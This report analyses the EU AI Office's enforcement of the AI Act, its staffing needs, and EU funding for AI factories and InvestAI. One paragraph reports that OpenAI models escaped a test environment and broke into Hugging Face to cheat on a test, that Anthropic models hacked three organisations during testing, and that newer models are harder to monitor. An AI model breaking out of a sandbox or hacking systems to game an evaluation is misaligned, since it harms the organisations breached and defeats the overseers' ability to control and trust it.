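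The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026) that developers also risk a fine if they ignore a request or refuse access to a model.

Before the Office evaluates a model or orders changes, it can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and it can often avoid going further. If the developer promises to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter, much as it settles competition cases. This takes less time than a contested case, but someone at the Office still has to judge whether the promised measures would work.

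Contested cases need lawyers as well as engineers. On 20 July 2026 the Commission adopted procedural rules that give developers rights of defence and access to the case file, protect confidential information and set time limits for imposing fines, according to Patašiūtė, Prakapavičius and Tihomirova (2026) in *European Legal Update*. Investigators can also interview company staff, as McNeil (2026) noted in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*.

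Under the Digital Omnibus, the Office also supervises most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. For these systems it enforces the Act's bans and the new transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine. ChatGPT is in both groups, since the Commission has designated it a very large search engine (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The Office has also opened a complaint tool for the public, a whistleblower tool for people who work with AI developers and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

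The AI Office will have more work in 2027. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the first rules for high-risk AI systems apply from December 2027. The Office hopes to fill about 40 new posts that year, but some of the new staff will be taken up by these added duties.

### The first four months

Until August 2026 the Office relied on cooperation, mainly through what it calls technical compliance dialogues. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, found the Office very cooperative in that period. The Office still describes the dialogues as its preferred first tool, and has said that they may intensify now that it can use formal powers when they fail.

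The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office expected developers to have already checked whether their models posed systemic risk, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the code of practice or found another way to comply. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55, which covers testing for and reducing such risks.

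OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were among the recipients, according to an MLex report that Risto Uuk described to Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. Meta has not signed the code of practice. Under the Commission's guidelines, companies that haven't signed can expect more requests and have to give more detail, while the Commission places more trust in signatories. The code saves the Office some work if signatories deserve that trust.

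That autumn the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents during tests of their models. Stan reported that in July, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on the test. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had hacked three organisations during testing. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models are technically harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays these details from the news site Rapporteur.

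The AI Office does not appear to have gone beyond questions by late November, but four months without a fine is normal for the Commission. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, applied to the largest platforms from August 2023. The Commission opened a case against X within months but issued no fines in the first year, and it fined AliExpress €550 million in July 2026, almost three years after the duties began. The DSA team also had more staff than the AI Office, and experience from years of competition cases. This pace may be too slow for AI, since developers may replace a model several times in the three years that a case like AliExpress can take.

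### Testing the figure of 160

The best-known estimate of what the Office needs comes from the think tank Pour Demain. In a report published by May 2026, it found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked for the same number in an open letter, which AI Founders reported that September.

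Neither Christoph nor AI Founders explains how Pour Demain arrived at 160. Readers can still compare the figure with the current staff and the number of companies they supervise.

Pour Demain's target of 160 people is for supervising general-purpose models alone, whereas the Office's own hiring plan for 2025, which also implied about 160 people, covered all six units. The target is more than double the 72 people now in the two enforcement units, and the true gap is wider because some of those 72 work on AI systems. The target looks almost met only when compared with the whole Office, which had 145 staff in July 2026.

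Soares names eight large developers in connection with the code of practice: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and X. The table divides the staff among them.

| Group | People | People per developer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety unit, July 2026 | 38 | About 5 |
| Both enforcement units, July 2026 | 72 | 9 |
| Both units plus the 38 proposed posts | 110 | About 14 |
| Pour Demain's target for 2030 | 160 | 20 |

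Five people per developer is a small staff. The Commission lists five kinds of systemic risk, which closely match the five risks in its safety contracts. Assigning one specialist to each risk for each of the eight developers would take 40 people. That is slightly more than the whole safety unit, which also needs managers and assistants.

But the Office could share specialists across developers, because a biologist who has designed a good test for one company's model can use most of it on the next. The need for specialists therefore grows more slowly than the number of developers. The list of eight is also rough. Some of these companies may have no model with systemic risk, and the list leaves out Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, which the Office also monitors.

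So 160 is a reasonable target, though I would not treat it as a threshold. The same arithmetic could support 110 people if the Office checks only a sample of what developers report, or well over 160 if it tests every major release. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Axel Voss (2024), a German member of the European Parliament, wanted more than 200 people during 2025. He was counting everyone who would implement the Act, so the two figures do not measure the same thing.

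The target is within reach. Growing from 72 to 160 people would mean adding 88, at about €9 million a year if all of them were external staff at the Commission's average rate. If the Office fills its 38 proposed posts in 2027, it would need another 50 people over the following three years, or about 17 a year. It has grown faster than that since December 2024, by roughly 25 people a year, if Voss's count of around 30 at that time is comparable with the count of 72.

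### What more staff would not fix

Voss was still dissatisfied in autumn 2026, but his complaint was now about speed. He told Politico that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-changing field and that enforcement of the Act was below the level he would like. He belongs to the same German party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, so his criticism is harder to dismiss as opposition politics.

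The New York Times reached a similar view that September, after more than 20 interviews on how governments were coping with AI. Its reporters Adam Satariano and Cecilia Kang found that limited staff and money had hampered enforcement of the Act and that the Office was still building the technical knowledge it needed. According to Uuk's summary in the October newsletter, they also described two problems largely unrelated to staff numbers.

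One is legal, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so the break-in at Hugging Face fell into a grey area. An Office with 160 supervisors would have faced the same doubt about its powers, though it might have heard of the incident sooner. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

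The Commission disagrees that the law falls short. At a summit in Dublin in October, Henna Virkkunen repeatedly said that the Act was sufficient for the risks of autonomous AI agents. But Jahangir noted that scientific advisers have called for stronger oversight of models that companies develop for internal use in Europe. Staffing is the main question if Virkkunen is right, but if the advisers are right, some of the most capable models may escape proper supervision however many people the Office hires.

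The other problem is political. Von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to toughen AI regulation, because doing so might hurt the EU economically and geopolitically if other countries did not follow.

### Help from outside the Office

The Commission can answer its critics by pointing to the 38 extra posts it has proposed, which depend on the 2027 budget, and to a good deal of help that no headcount of the Office includes.

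The scientific panel of 60 independent experts is the most visible part of that help. The panel can send the Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a systemic risk that can trigger an evaluation, and the Office can appoint panel members to carry it out. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that in July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on these alerts for a year, until its own powers began. The plan seems to have achieved little, because the year was over or nearly over when the panel first met. On 3 August 2026 the Commission wrote that this meeting had taken place "recently".

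The panel, chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is now at work, but its members are advisers who also support the national authorities. If each member gave the Office one day a week, which may be an overestimate, together they would add the equivalent of 12 full-time staff.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives the Office's department help that is most useful against cyberattacks, the risk that drew the most attention in 2026. This help would be less useful against biological weapons or the manipulation of people.

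National authorities supervise most other AI systems, which takes a lot of work off the Office. They can request documents, evaluate systems already on the market and impose fines (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). They have no such role for general-purpose models.

Many of these authorities are also behind schedule. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would serve as their single contact point. In Poland, the finance ministry's objections ended a plan to give the new AI regulator its own bureau. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap*, a draft law from February 2026 would place the regulator's support staff in the digital ministry, whose policies the regulator is supposed to oversee independently.

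Outside contractors may add more to the Office's testing capacity than any of these bodies do, because the €9 million of safety contracts pays for people who build and run tests.

The largest contribution comes from the developers of systemic-risk models, who must themselves evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Office checks that they do this properly, which takes far fewer people than doing all the testing itself.

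The critics' best argument is that the most demanding duties rely on what developers declare about themselves. Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA raised this objection in a November 2026 letter to the EU's national leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, for example about how much computing a model used or how it did in safety tests. They also asked the Commission to follow up its requests for information with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

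The number of staff the Office needs therefore depends mostly on how far it can rely on the developers' reports. A unit of 38 people could read and compare those reports, but it would struggle to repeat even a sample of the tests for several companies that frequently release new models.

### Which shortage matters most?

A shortage of technical skill probably limits the Office's evaluations most. New posts help only if the Office can fill them with people who know how to test advanced models, and its slow hiring, fixed pay and citizenship rule make that harder. For orders and fines, political will seems to matter more than any of these factors.

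The AI Office has had less money than Britain's AI Security Institute, which started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to figures from the Center for Future Generations cited by Transformer. Neither sum is necessarily a yearly budget. At an estimated running cost of €20 million a year, €46.5 million would fund the whole AI Office for a little over two years. The British institute spends its money on research and testing and, unlike the AI Office, does not have to run investigations or promote the use of AI in industry.

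Computing power is less likely to limit the Office's work. When the Office tests a model through an API, the model runs on the developer's machines. The Office needs substantial hardware mainly to run a model itself, for instance one that anyone can download, or to keep a developer from seeing the test questions. It also buys some cloud computing through its safety contracts.

EuroHPC's supercomputers would suit larger tests, but it is unclear whether the Office may use them for enforcement. The Commission did not mention them when it presented the Office's enforcement tools in August 2026. The Office coordinates the AI factories built around these machines, but that does not by itself entitle it to computing time. Guaranteeing a share for safety testing would cost little relative to the size of these programmes, and would be most useful if developers refused to let the Office test their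 models in private.

Political will is hard to measure, but there are signs that it is limited. In July 2026, after the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under its law on digital markets, US President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would face serious consequences. Most of the leading AI developers are also American. Once the evidence is ready, deciding to fine one of them takes few extra staff, but commissioners must be willing to risk a similar reaction.

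That same month, researchers and civil-society groups sent a letter urging von der Leyen and Virkkunen to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and several members of the European Parliament, according to CERNAI, an AI research centre at the University of Pavia. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. She wanted the Office to concentrate its limited staff on the few companies with the most capable models, and not to wait for a major incident. Early reports suggested that the Office had a similar plan. Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, expected it to begin with safety and security problems that are common among developers.

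Some national governments have not wanted a more forceful Office. The first compromise text in the Digital Omnibus negotiations required the Office to open proceedings whenever it had a reasonable suspicion. The Cypriot presidency of the Council then made this optional, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*. The change is defensible because a regulator with few staff needs some freedom to choose its cases, but it also makes it easier for the Office to avoid politically awkward ones.

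The think tank Bruegel has asked whether an independent EU agency should take over the Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act and the EU's laws on platforms and digital markets. In finance, the European Securities and Markets Authority already supervises credit rating agencies directly and can fine them. An independent agency's decisions could be less influenced by trade disputes with Washington. But the agency would still have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists, and setting it up could take much of the time the AI Office needs for its first cases.

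## How much EU money is in the AI factories?

About €1.3 billion of EU money is planned for the AI factories, half of a €2.6 billion programme that national governments co-fund. By the end of August 2026, EuroHPC had signed contracts for six AI machines, which contractually committed some €486 million of the EU's half. The figure of around €10 billion that some sources give covers European supercomputing in general since 2021.

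### What an AI factory consists of

An AI factory's supercomputer can be new, upgraded, or one that EuroHPC was already buying for science. The factory's staff offer training, programming help and cloud services. They also run "data labs", where users can find public datasets and reuse industrial data securely, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026).

The 19 factories are in 16 countries, because Germany, Poland and Spain have two each. The 13 antennas offer local support and remote access to a partner factory's supercomputer. They have none of their own, so EuroHPC can extend the network without buying a new one each time. Some antennas are outside the EU, for example in Britain, Switzerland and Serbia.

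EuroHPC owns LUMI-AI, the machine for the Finnish factory, and a consortium from six countries hosts it, according to the LUMI project. At the gigafactories, EuroHPC and national governments will instead buy computing time from the consortia that build them.

The factories mainly serve startups and small companies, though researchers can use them too. EuroHPC JU (2026) promises eligible European users free access to HammerHAI, the factory in Stuttgart. In Barcelona, however, EuroHPC shares the computing time with the host consortium in proportion to what each invested, according to EuroHPC JU's *Contract Signed to Boost MareNostrum 5’s AI Capabilities* (2026). The EU pays for half of that machine, so EuroHPC allocates about half of its computing time.

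### How the €2.6 billion adds up

EuroHPC selected seven factories in December 2024, six in March 2025 and six in October 2025 (EuroHPC JU, 2025). It added the antennas that October.

| Selection | Total (€ million) | EU half (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven factories, December 2024 | 1,500 | 750 |
| Six factories, March 2025 | 485 | 243 |
| Six factories, October 2025 | 500 | 250 |
| 13 antennas, October 2025 | 110 | 55 |
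| **Total** | **About 2,600** | **About 1,300** |

EUbusiness reported the EU's announced half for the first seven factories, and AIwire's *EuroHPC JU Selects AI Factory Antennas to Broaden AI Factories Initiative* (2025) reported it for the antennas. For the other 12 factories, the table uses half of the joint totals, which assumes an equal split. The joint total is about €485 million for the March 2025 group, according to ActuIA's *EuroHPC selects six new sites including one in France*, and over €500 million for the October group, according to the European Commission.

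Assuming an equal split may slightly overstate the EU's share. According to EUbusiness' *Boost for Europe’s AI developers with ‘AI Factories’ call for proposals* (2024), the EU contribution was close to €1 billion when EuroHPC opened its call in September 2024, and member states were due to match it. Paying half for all 19 factories would cost the EU about €1.24 billion. Either EuroHPC has added money since then, or national governments are paying more than half for the later factories. Without extra money, the EU's total would be about €1.05 billion, including the antennas.

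Horizon Europe pays the EU's share of the factories' services, according to Evertiq's *EU makes a push to boost European AI innovation*, while Digital Europe funds the machines, which cost far more. For example, Horizon Europe is giving the Italian factory €15 million over three years from April 2025, according to the University of Bologna, whereas Digital Europe is paying €145 million towards its supercomputer. If all 19 factories received €15 million for services, the total would be €285 million, a little over a fifth of the EU's €1.3 billion. The real share is probably lower, since Italy's factory is one of the largest.

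### The six signed contracts

The contracts below cover the purchase, delivery, installation and maintenance of each machine. Digital Europe pays half of every one.

| Machine | Announced in 2026 | Total (€ million) | EU half (€ million) | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MareNostrum 5 upgrade, Spain | January | 129.0 | 64.5 | Installation from early 2026 |
| HammerHAI, Germany | March | 55.0 | 27.5 | In operation in the second half of 2026 |
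| Mimer, Sweden | April | 29.8 | 14.9 | Installation from 2026 |
| IT4LIA, Italy | April | 290.0 | 145.0 | No date announced |
| MeluXina-AI, Luxembourg | July | 80.0 | 40.0 | Installation from autumn 2026 |
| LUMI-AI, Finland | August | 387.8 | 193.9 | Open to users in 2027 |
| **Total** | | **971.6** | **485.8** | |

EuroHPC JU (2026) counted LUMI-AI as its sixth contract for an AI factory machine. Because these contracts are signed, the €486 million is committed EU money. According to the official notice in Tenders Electronic Daily (2026), EuroHPC concluded the Italian contract on 14 April for the full €290 million.

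That leaves roughly €800 million of the EU's half. Some of it is also firm, including the Horizon Europe grant for the Italian factory. But ten factories that need a new machine had no announced purchase contract by the end of August, so much of the remaining money was still indicative. The Commission nevertheless describes the whole €2.6 billion as "committed".

Governments outside the EU also pay part of the national half. Norway is paying €20.4 million towards LUMI-AI, according to Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026), and Türkiye is helping to pay for the upgrade in Barcelona. Some contributions are small, such as the Czech payment for LUMI-AI, which IT4Innovations' *Czech Republic Gains Access to One of Europe’s Most Powerful Supercomputers* (2026) puts at €7.37 million, less than 2% of the price. States may also have used EU recovery money for part of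 their share, which the 2026 EuroHPC amendment allows.

### What €80 million buys in Luxembourg

MeluXina-AI is a useful example because EuroHPC has published both its price and its number of chips. The machine costs €80 million, of which €40 million comes from Digital Europe and €40 million is the national share. EuroHPC JU signed the contract with the Italian company E4 Computer Engineering, which will use Dell servers (EuroHPC JU, 2026). LuxProvide, Luxembourg's supercomputing centre, will host and run the machine at two sites.

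The contract covers 252 computing nodes with four NVIDIA GB200 graphics processors (GPUs) each, or 1,008 GPUs in total. That is about €79,000 per GPU, of which the EU pays €40,000. The price is high because it includes a share of the storage, network, cooling and maintenance. It excludes some of what the factory needs to run, such as support staff.

EuroHPC JU had planned for MeluXina-AI to have over 2,100 accelerators, according to its description of the factories' services. That is more than twice the number in the contract. A GB200 GPU does the work of roughly two to two and a half H100s when training a model, so the machine should have between 2,000 and 2,500 H100-equivalents. Luxembourg is therefore getting about the computing power it expected if the plan assumed H100s, but only about half if the plan assumed the newer chips.

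Either way, MeluXina-AI is modest next to JUPITER, the supercomputer behind one of Germany's two factories, which has about 24,000 H100-equivalents. The "over 20 exaflops" that EuroHPC advertises for MeluXina-AI isn't directly comparable with the one exaflop JUPITER is known for. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second, but MeluXina-AI's figure is for fast, low-precision AI arithmetic, while JUPITER's is for the much more precise arithmetic used in scientific simulation.

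The published speeds also suggest that small machines are worse value than large ones. HammerHAI and the Italian machine use the same type of NVIDIA system, and EuroHPC gives the peak speed of each for running AI models. HammerHAI costs €55 million for at least 15 exaflops, or about €3.7 million per exaflop. EuroHPC JU (2026) expects the Italian machine to provide more than 160 exaflops for €290 million, or about €1.8 million per exaflop. Differences in storage and other equipment may explain some of the gap, and peak speeds are a crude measure. Still, spreading the budget over 19 sites probably buys less computing than a few large machines would, though it gives more countries their own centre.

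### What the larger totals add

EuroHPC puts overall investment in supercomputing infrastructure and AI factories at around €10 billion for 2021–2027. That sum includes the €2.6 billion for the factories.

EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists EU funding for all of EuroHPC's work as €2.1 billion from Digital Europe, €1.7 billion from Horizon Europe and €300 million from the Connecting Europe Facility, an infrastructure programme. That is €4.1 billion in total, and an equal national match would bring it to €8.2 billion. EuroHPC does not explain the gap of about €1.8 billion between this and the €10 billion figure. The gap could be private contributions or national spending beyond the match, or the €10 billion could be an older plan's figure, rounded up generously.

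If the factories and antennas get €1.3 billion, they account for nearly a third of the €4.1 billion. The rest pays for general scientific supercomputers, quantum computers, research on European chips and software, and now the first stage of the gigafactories. In January 2026, EuroHPC listed purchase budgets of €1.23 billion for its general machines and upgrades, including €578 million from the EU. EuroHPC also pays half the running costs of its largest machines and 35% of those for mid-range machines and upgrades.

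Some of this spending benefits the factories but is not in their budget. EuroHPC budgeted €568 million to buy JUPITER and its French counterpart, Alice Recoque. Both machines serve factories from the March 2025 group, but that group's entire budget was €485 million, so it cannot have included the full cost of the two machines. The €2.6 billion therefore understates the cost of the hardware available to the factories.

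### What is running, and who uses it

At least two factories are running new machines suited to large AI work. JUPITER ranked fifth in the world in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). LISA appeared in the same ranking for the first time. It adds 166 servers, each with eight GPUs, to the Leonardo supercomputer in Bologna. EuroHPC JU (2025) describes LISA as the first EuroHPC system designed from the start for AI. EuroHPC bought LISA separately from the €290 million machine in the table.

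The full plan is for 15 new AI supercomputers and one major upgrade, which EuroHPC expects to increase Europe's AI computing capacity fivefold, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026). The other three factories rely on JUPITER, Alice Recoque and Daedalus, a Greek machine that was still being installed in January 2026. EuroHPC signed the contract for Alice Recoque in November 2025 and expects the machine to arrive in 2027.

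Purchases have taken a long time in some countries. EuroHPC selected the Finnish site in December 2024, opened the tender in May 2025 and announced the contract in August 2026. LUMI expects to deploy the machine in the second half of 2027, at least two and a half years after the site's selection. EuroHPC said the Italian factory was due to have its new supercomputer from the beginning of 2026, but it signed the contract only that April. Luxembourg's tender was faster, taking five months from launch to contract, but it did not begin until February 2026.

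Several AI factories began work in April 2025 on existing supercomputers, before their own machines arrived, and the Swedish factory had supported more than 200 European companies a year later, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). That is a fair sign of demand but weaker evidence of results, because "support" can range from a training course to months of computing time, and EuroHPC does not report what the companies achieved. EuroHPC also reports awarding 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects, but this figure covers all its supercomputers since December 2021 and counts time awarded, which may exceed the time used.

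The EU's auditors have so far said more about EuroHPC's finances than about the factories' performance. According to ERA Portal Austria (2025), they found in their report on 2024 that EuroHPC faced "huge difficulties" in reaching its target for contributions from private members by the end of 2027, and that it had not widened the ways those members could contribute. These difficulties make any private money in the €10 billion less certain, but they do not put the six machine contracts at risk, since the EU and the participating countries pay for them.

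An earlier, broader audit of EU spending on AI found that no EU body coordinated the projects and that three separate programmes had each paid for a classification of AI, according to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find*. EuroHPC's single network should reduce such duplication, although 19 factories with overlapping specialities could still repeat each other's work. Health, for instance, is a priority in Barcelona, Finland, Sweden, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Galicia and Kraków.

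### Is anything set aside for AI safety?

EuroHPC does not list any AI factory funding or computing time reserved for AI safety research. Its open-ended list of priority sectors covers fields that use AI, such as health, manufacturing, climate, space, finance, cybersecurity and farming, and does not include the study of dangerous behaviour in advanced models.

Safety researchers can still compete for computing time under the general rules. EuroHPC has a track for scientific projects that use AI or large amounts of data. It reviews applications in about a month and grants allocations for 12 months. Companies have three tracks of their own, from small trials to large projects.

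Some factories offer safety-related help. HammerHAI advises companies on AI ethics and risk management, and the Italian factory helps companies check that they comply with rules on data and AI. These services help companies use AI responsibly, but they don't fund research into whether the most capable models are safe.

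## What is in the €200 billion of InvestAI?

InvestAI's €200 billion consists of about €150 billion that private investors said they were ready to spend and €50 billion that the Commission said it would add. The private pledge is conditional and not binding. The Commission planned to draw its part initially from existing EU programmes and does not appear to have published a breakdown. No one seems to publicly track progress towards the total.

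### The February 2025 announcement

The split comes from *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), in which she welcomed a pledge of €150 billion "from providers, investors and industry" and announced that the EU could "top up" this sum by €50 billion. She did not mention the €20 billion for gigafactories. The European Commission's launch text that day included the €20 billion but not the split.

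The Brussels Times' *Von der Leyen launches EU's AI plan with €200 billion in investment* includes the €20 billion gigafactory fund in the Commission's €50 billion. That is the natural reading, and it leaves €30 billion for everything else. But it isn't certain, because the Commission wanted other investors to contribute to the fund. Some of the €20 billion could therefore be private, which would make the public part of InvestAI smaller than €50 billion.

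Even people who follow the subject closely mix up the figures. EDRi's *The EU spends billions on AI, but can anyone track the money?* (2026) summarises research by the think tank Open Future, but gives the size of the fund as €50 billion instead of the €20 billion in the research.

The Commission set no deadline for the €200 billion and did not define which investments count. Two days before the speech, French President Emmanuel Macron had announced a €109 billion plan for AI projects in France, according to *EU to mobilise €200 billion for AI investment* (Kroet, 2025). Von der Leyen did not say whether any of that money would also count towards her total.

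### Who pledged the €150 billion?

The pledge came through the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group led by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst. More than 60 European companies joined at its launch, according to General Catalyst's *Launching the ‘EU AI Champions Initiative’ to Unlock Europe’s Full Potential* (2025). They included Airbus, Volkswagen and the French AI developer Mistral.

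More than 20 international investors, including Blackstone, KKR, EQT and General Catalyst itself, offered the money, according to the launch statement carried by Electronic Specifier's *€150 billion for AI-related opportunities in Europe*. They "stand ready" to spend €150 billion on AI-related opportunities in Europe over five years, an average of €30 billion a year until early 2030. CSIS's *The EU AI Continent Action Plan*, an analysis by a Washington think tank, incorrectly credits the pledge to the companies described above.

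The €150 billion is not guaranteed, because "stand ready" creates no legal obligation. The investors have not disclosed how much each would contribute, and they said the total included "previously raised funds", so some of it was money they already had. They also made the spending depend on Europe creating "a transparent and targeted, competition-driven AI framework" with viable investment opportunities.

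In its launch post, General Catalyst said it wanted simpler regulation, harmonised technology laws and fewer barriers to scaling up AI. A few months later, the EU AI Champions Initiative published an open letter asking the Commission to pause the AI Act's main obligations for two years. *From Frameworks to Factories*, an Open Future report (Warso and Keseru, 2026), treats the letter as part of the pledge and concludes that the companies tied the €150 billion to deregulation. The connection is looser than that, because the letter's signatories were mainly heads of companies such as Airbus and ASML, and they did not mention the money. The condition comes from General Catalyst's post, which is vaguer than the letter.

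The companies got part of what they asked for. The Digital Omnibus postponed the first rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027, but the rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025. The investors do not appear to have said whether this meets their condition.

Whether €150 billion is a lot depends on what counts as AI investment. Venture capital firms put about $17.5 billion into European AI companies in 2025, up from just over $10 billion in 2024, according to *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* (Warso, 2026). At the 2025 rate, they would need almost ten years to invest €150 billion. Euronews gives a lower figure of $7–8 billion a year for the EU alone.

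But firms like Blackstone and KKR also buy established companies and infrastructure, so the pledge may cover much more than startups. Warso cites a far broader OECD estimate, which includes what companies and governments spend on putting AI to use. On that measure, the EU invested about €257 billion in AI in 2023. At that rate, it would reach €200 billion in under ten months without InvestAI.

### Where would the Commission's €50 billion come from?

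The Commission listed Digital Europe, Horizon Europe and InvestEU as initial sources of funding, but does not appear to have said how much each would provide, either in replies to members of the European Parliament or in budget documents. The size of the programmes gives some idea of how much they could provide.

Before the summit, the Commission was investing around €1 billion a year in AI, according to CSIS, which would come to €5 billion over five years. Digital Europe's budget for all purposes is just over €8 billion for 2021–2027. Unless the Commission diverted a large part of Horizon Europe to AI, most of the €50 billion would have to come from national governments, the European Investment Bank (EIB), private co-investors or the EU budget after 2027.

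Any regional development money that national governments added would also be relabelled EU money, since the EU had already allocated it. It would be hard to trace because the codes governments use to classify this spending have no category for AI.

The EIB's president, Nadia Calviño, said at the launch that the bank was stepping up its support for AI, but gave no amount. Its largest relevant programme is TechEU, under which the EIB and its venture capital arm, the European Investment Fund (EIF), plan to provide €70 billion of financing between 2025 and 2027. AI is only one of TechEU's priorities. The bank's public project database has no AI category, so outsiders have to search project descriptions for keywords.

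Analysts have tried to work out how much of the public money had actually been committed. In April 2025, CSIS counted only €7 billion from the Commission and member states together. That money was for EuroHPC, which also buys supercomputers for general science. A year later, Warso and Keseru counted €4.12 billion as "legally committed" through the 2026 EuroHPC amendment. This is too generous because the sum is a ceiling on the EU's contribution to everything EuroHPC does, as they acknowledge elsewhere in their report.

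The EU's share of the six signed contracts for AI factory machines was €486 million by the end of August 2026, about 1% of €50 billion. Even this money may not be part of InvestAI, because von der Leyen presented the AI factories separately in her speech, with their own €10 billion.

At launch, the part of the €50 billion that came from the current EU budget seems to have been entirely relabelled money, since the programmes behind it were years old. The Commission had little choice, as Warso acknowledges, because it cannot create new money in the middle of a seven-year budget. Relabelling can still change what the EU pays for. If the Commission moves €1 million of research money from another field to AI, total spending stays the same but AI gets €1 million more. But the Commission has not shown how much money it moved to AI.

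The closest thing to new money since then is the €2.9 billion increase in the InvestEU guarantee, which is not reserved for AI.

The €200 billion also looks less ambitious beside the EU's earlier targets. In 2018 the Commission aimed for €20 billion a year of public and private AI investment over the following decade, or €200 billion in total. If InvestAI runs for five years, like the investors' pledge, it amounts to €40 billion a year, twice the 2018 annual target. Warso and Keseru call InvestAI a tenfold increase, but they compare its €200 billion total with the €20 billion target for a single year.

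### How a guarantee becomes a much larger number

An invented project shows how InvestEU's expected investment can come to about 14 times its guarantee.

Suppose a company wants to build an AI data centre for €142 million. The EIB is willing to lend it €40 million because the EU guarantees the first €10 million of any loss. The EIB's involvement reassures other banks, which lend €60 million, and the company's owners provide the remaining €42 million. InvestEU's accounting treats the full €142 million as mobilised by the €10 million guarantee.

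The EU sets aside 40% of the guarantee, or €4 million. If the company repays the EIB, the EU pays nothing. If the company repays none of the loan, the EU pays the full €10 million and the EIB loses the other €30 million.

At the same rate, the Commission would need a guarantee of about €3.5 billion, with €1.4 billion in reserve, to announce €50 billion of investment. For the full €200 billion, it would need about €14 billion of guarantees and €5.6 billion in reserve. The Commission has not said that it calculated InvestAI this way, but the gigafactory fund also uses EU money to reduce other investors' risk.

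The multiplier varies widely between schemes. The table's figures for the AI factories come from von der Leyen's speech, and those for the last three schemes come from Warso and Keseru.

| Scheme | Starting sum | Expected investment | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvestEU, as first designed | €26.2 billion guarantee | €372 billion | 14 |
| AI factories | €10 billion | Over €100 billion | Over 10 |
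| European Tech Champions Initiative, second phase | €15 billion target | Up to €80 billion | 5 |
| TechEU | €70 billion | €250 billion | 3.6 |
| Defence Equity Facility | €175 million | About €500 million | 3 |

Von der Leyen claimed that the AI factories would unlock "over ten times more private investment" but gave no calculation. The Tech Champions Initiative invests in funds that back large, fast-growing technology companies. Its multiplier depends heavily on the starting sum, and would be 64 if measured against the €1.25 billion of their own money that the EIB and the EIF had committed by March 2026. The second phase began in July 2026 with support from governments and private institutions such as Santander and BBVA, according to EIF's *Europe launches €80 billion investment alliance to scale up tech leaders* (2026).

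These multipliers include all the investment in a project, even money that would have been invested without public support. If the company in the example could have borrowed everything from ordinary banks, the guarantee would have added nothing, but the official figure would still be €142 million. The same data centre could also count towards the targets of InvestEU, TechEU and InvestAI, so adding those targets together would risk overstating the total investment.

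The investors behind InvestAI's €150 billion announced their pledge the day before von der Leyen's speech, according to Fortune's *EU to mobilize $206 billion in AI investment* (2025), and she added the Commission's €50 billion to it. The €150 billion is therefore not the product of a multiplier, and it would be wrong to say that each public euro in InvestAI attracts three private ones.

### What can anyone show for it so far?

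Investors have put a lot of money into European AI since February 2025, but very little of it can be credited to InvestAI. For its article *Can EU’s €200B ‘InvestAI’ Initiative Close Europe’s AI Gap*, the magazine Communications of the ACM asked EU officials several times in 2025 for interviews about progress in finding contributors to InvestAI, and they declined. A Commission spokesperson pointed to the Champions' pledge. The Champions' spokeswoman repeated that the investors "stand ready to activate €150 billion" and gave no details.

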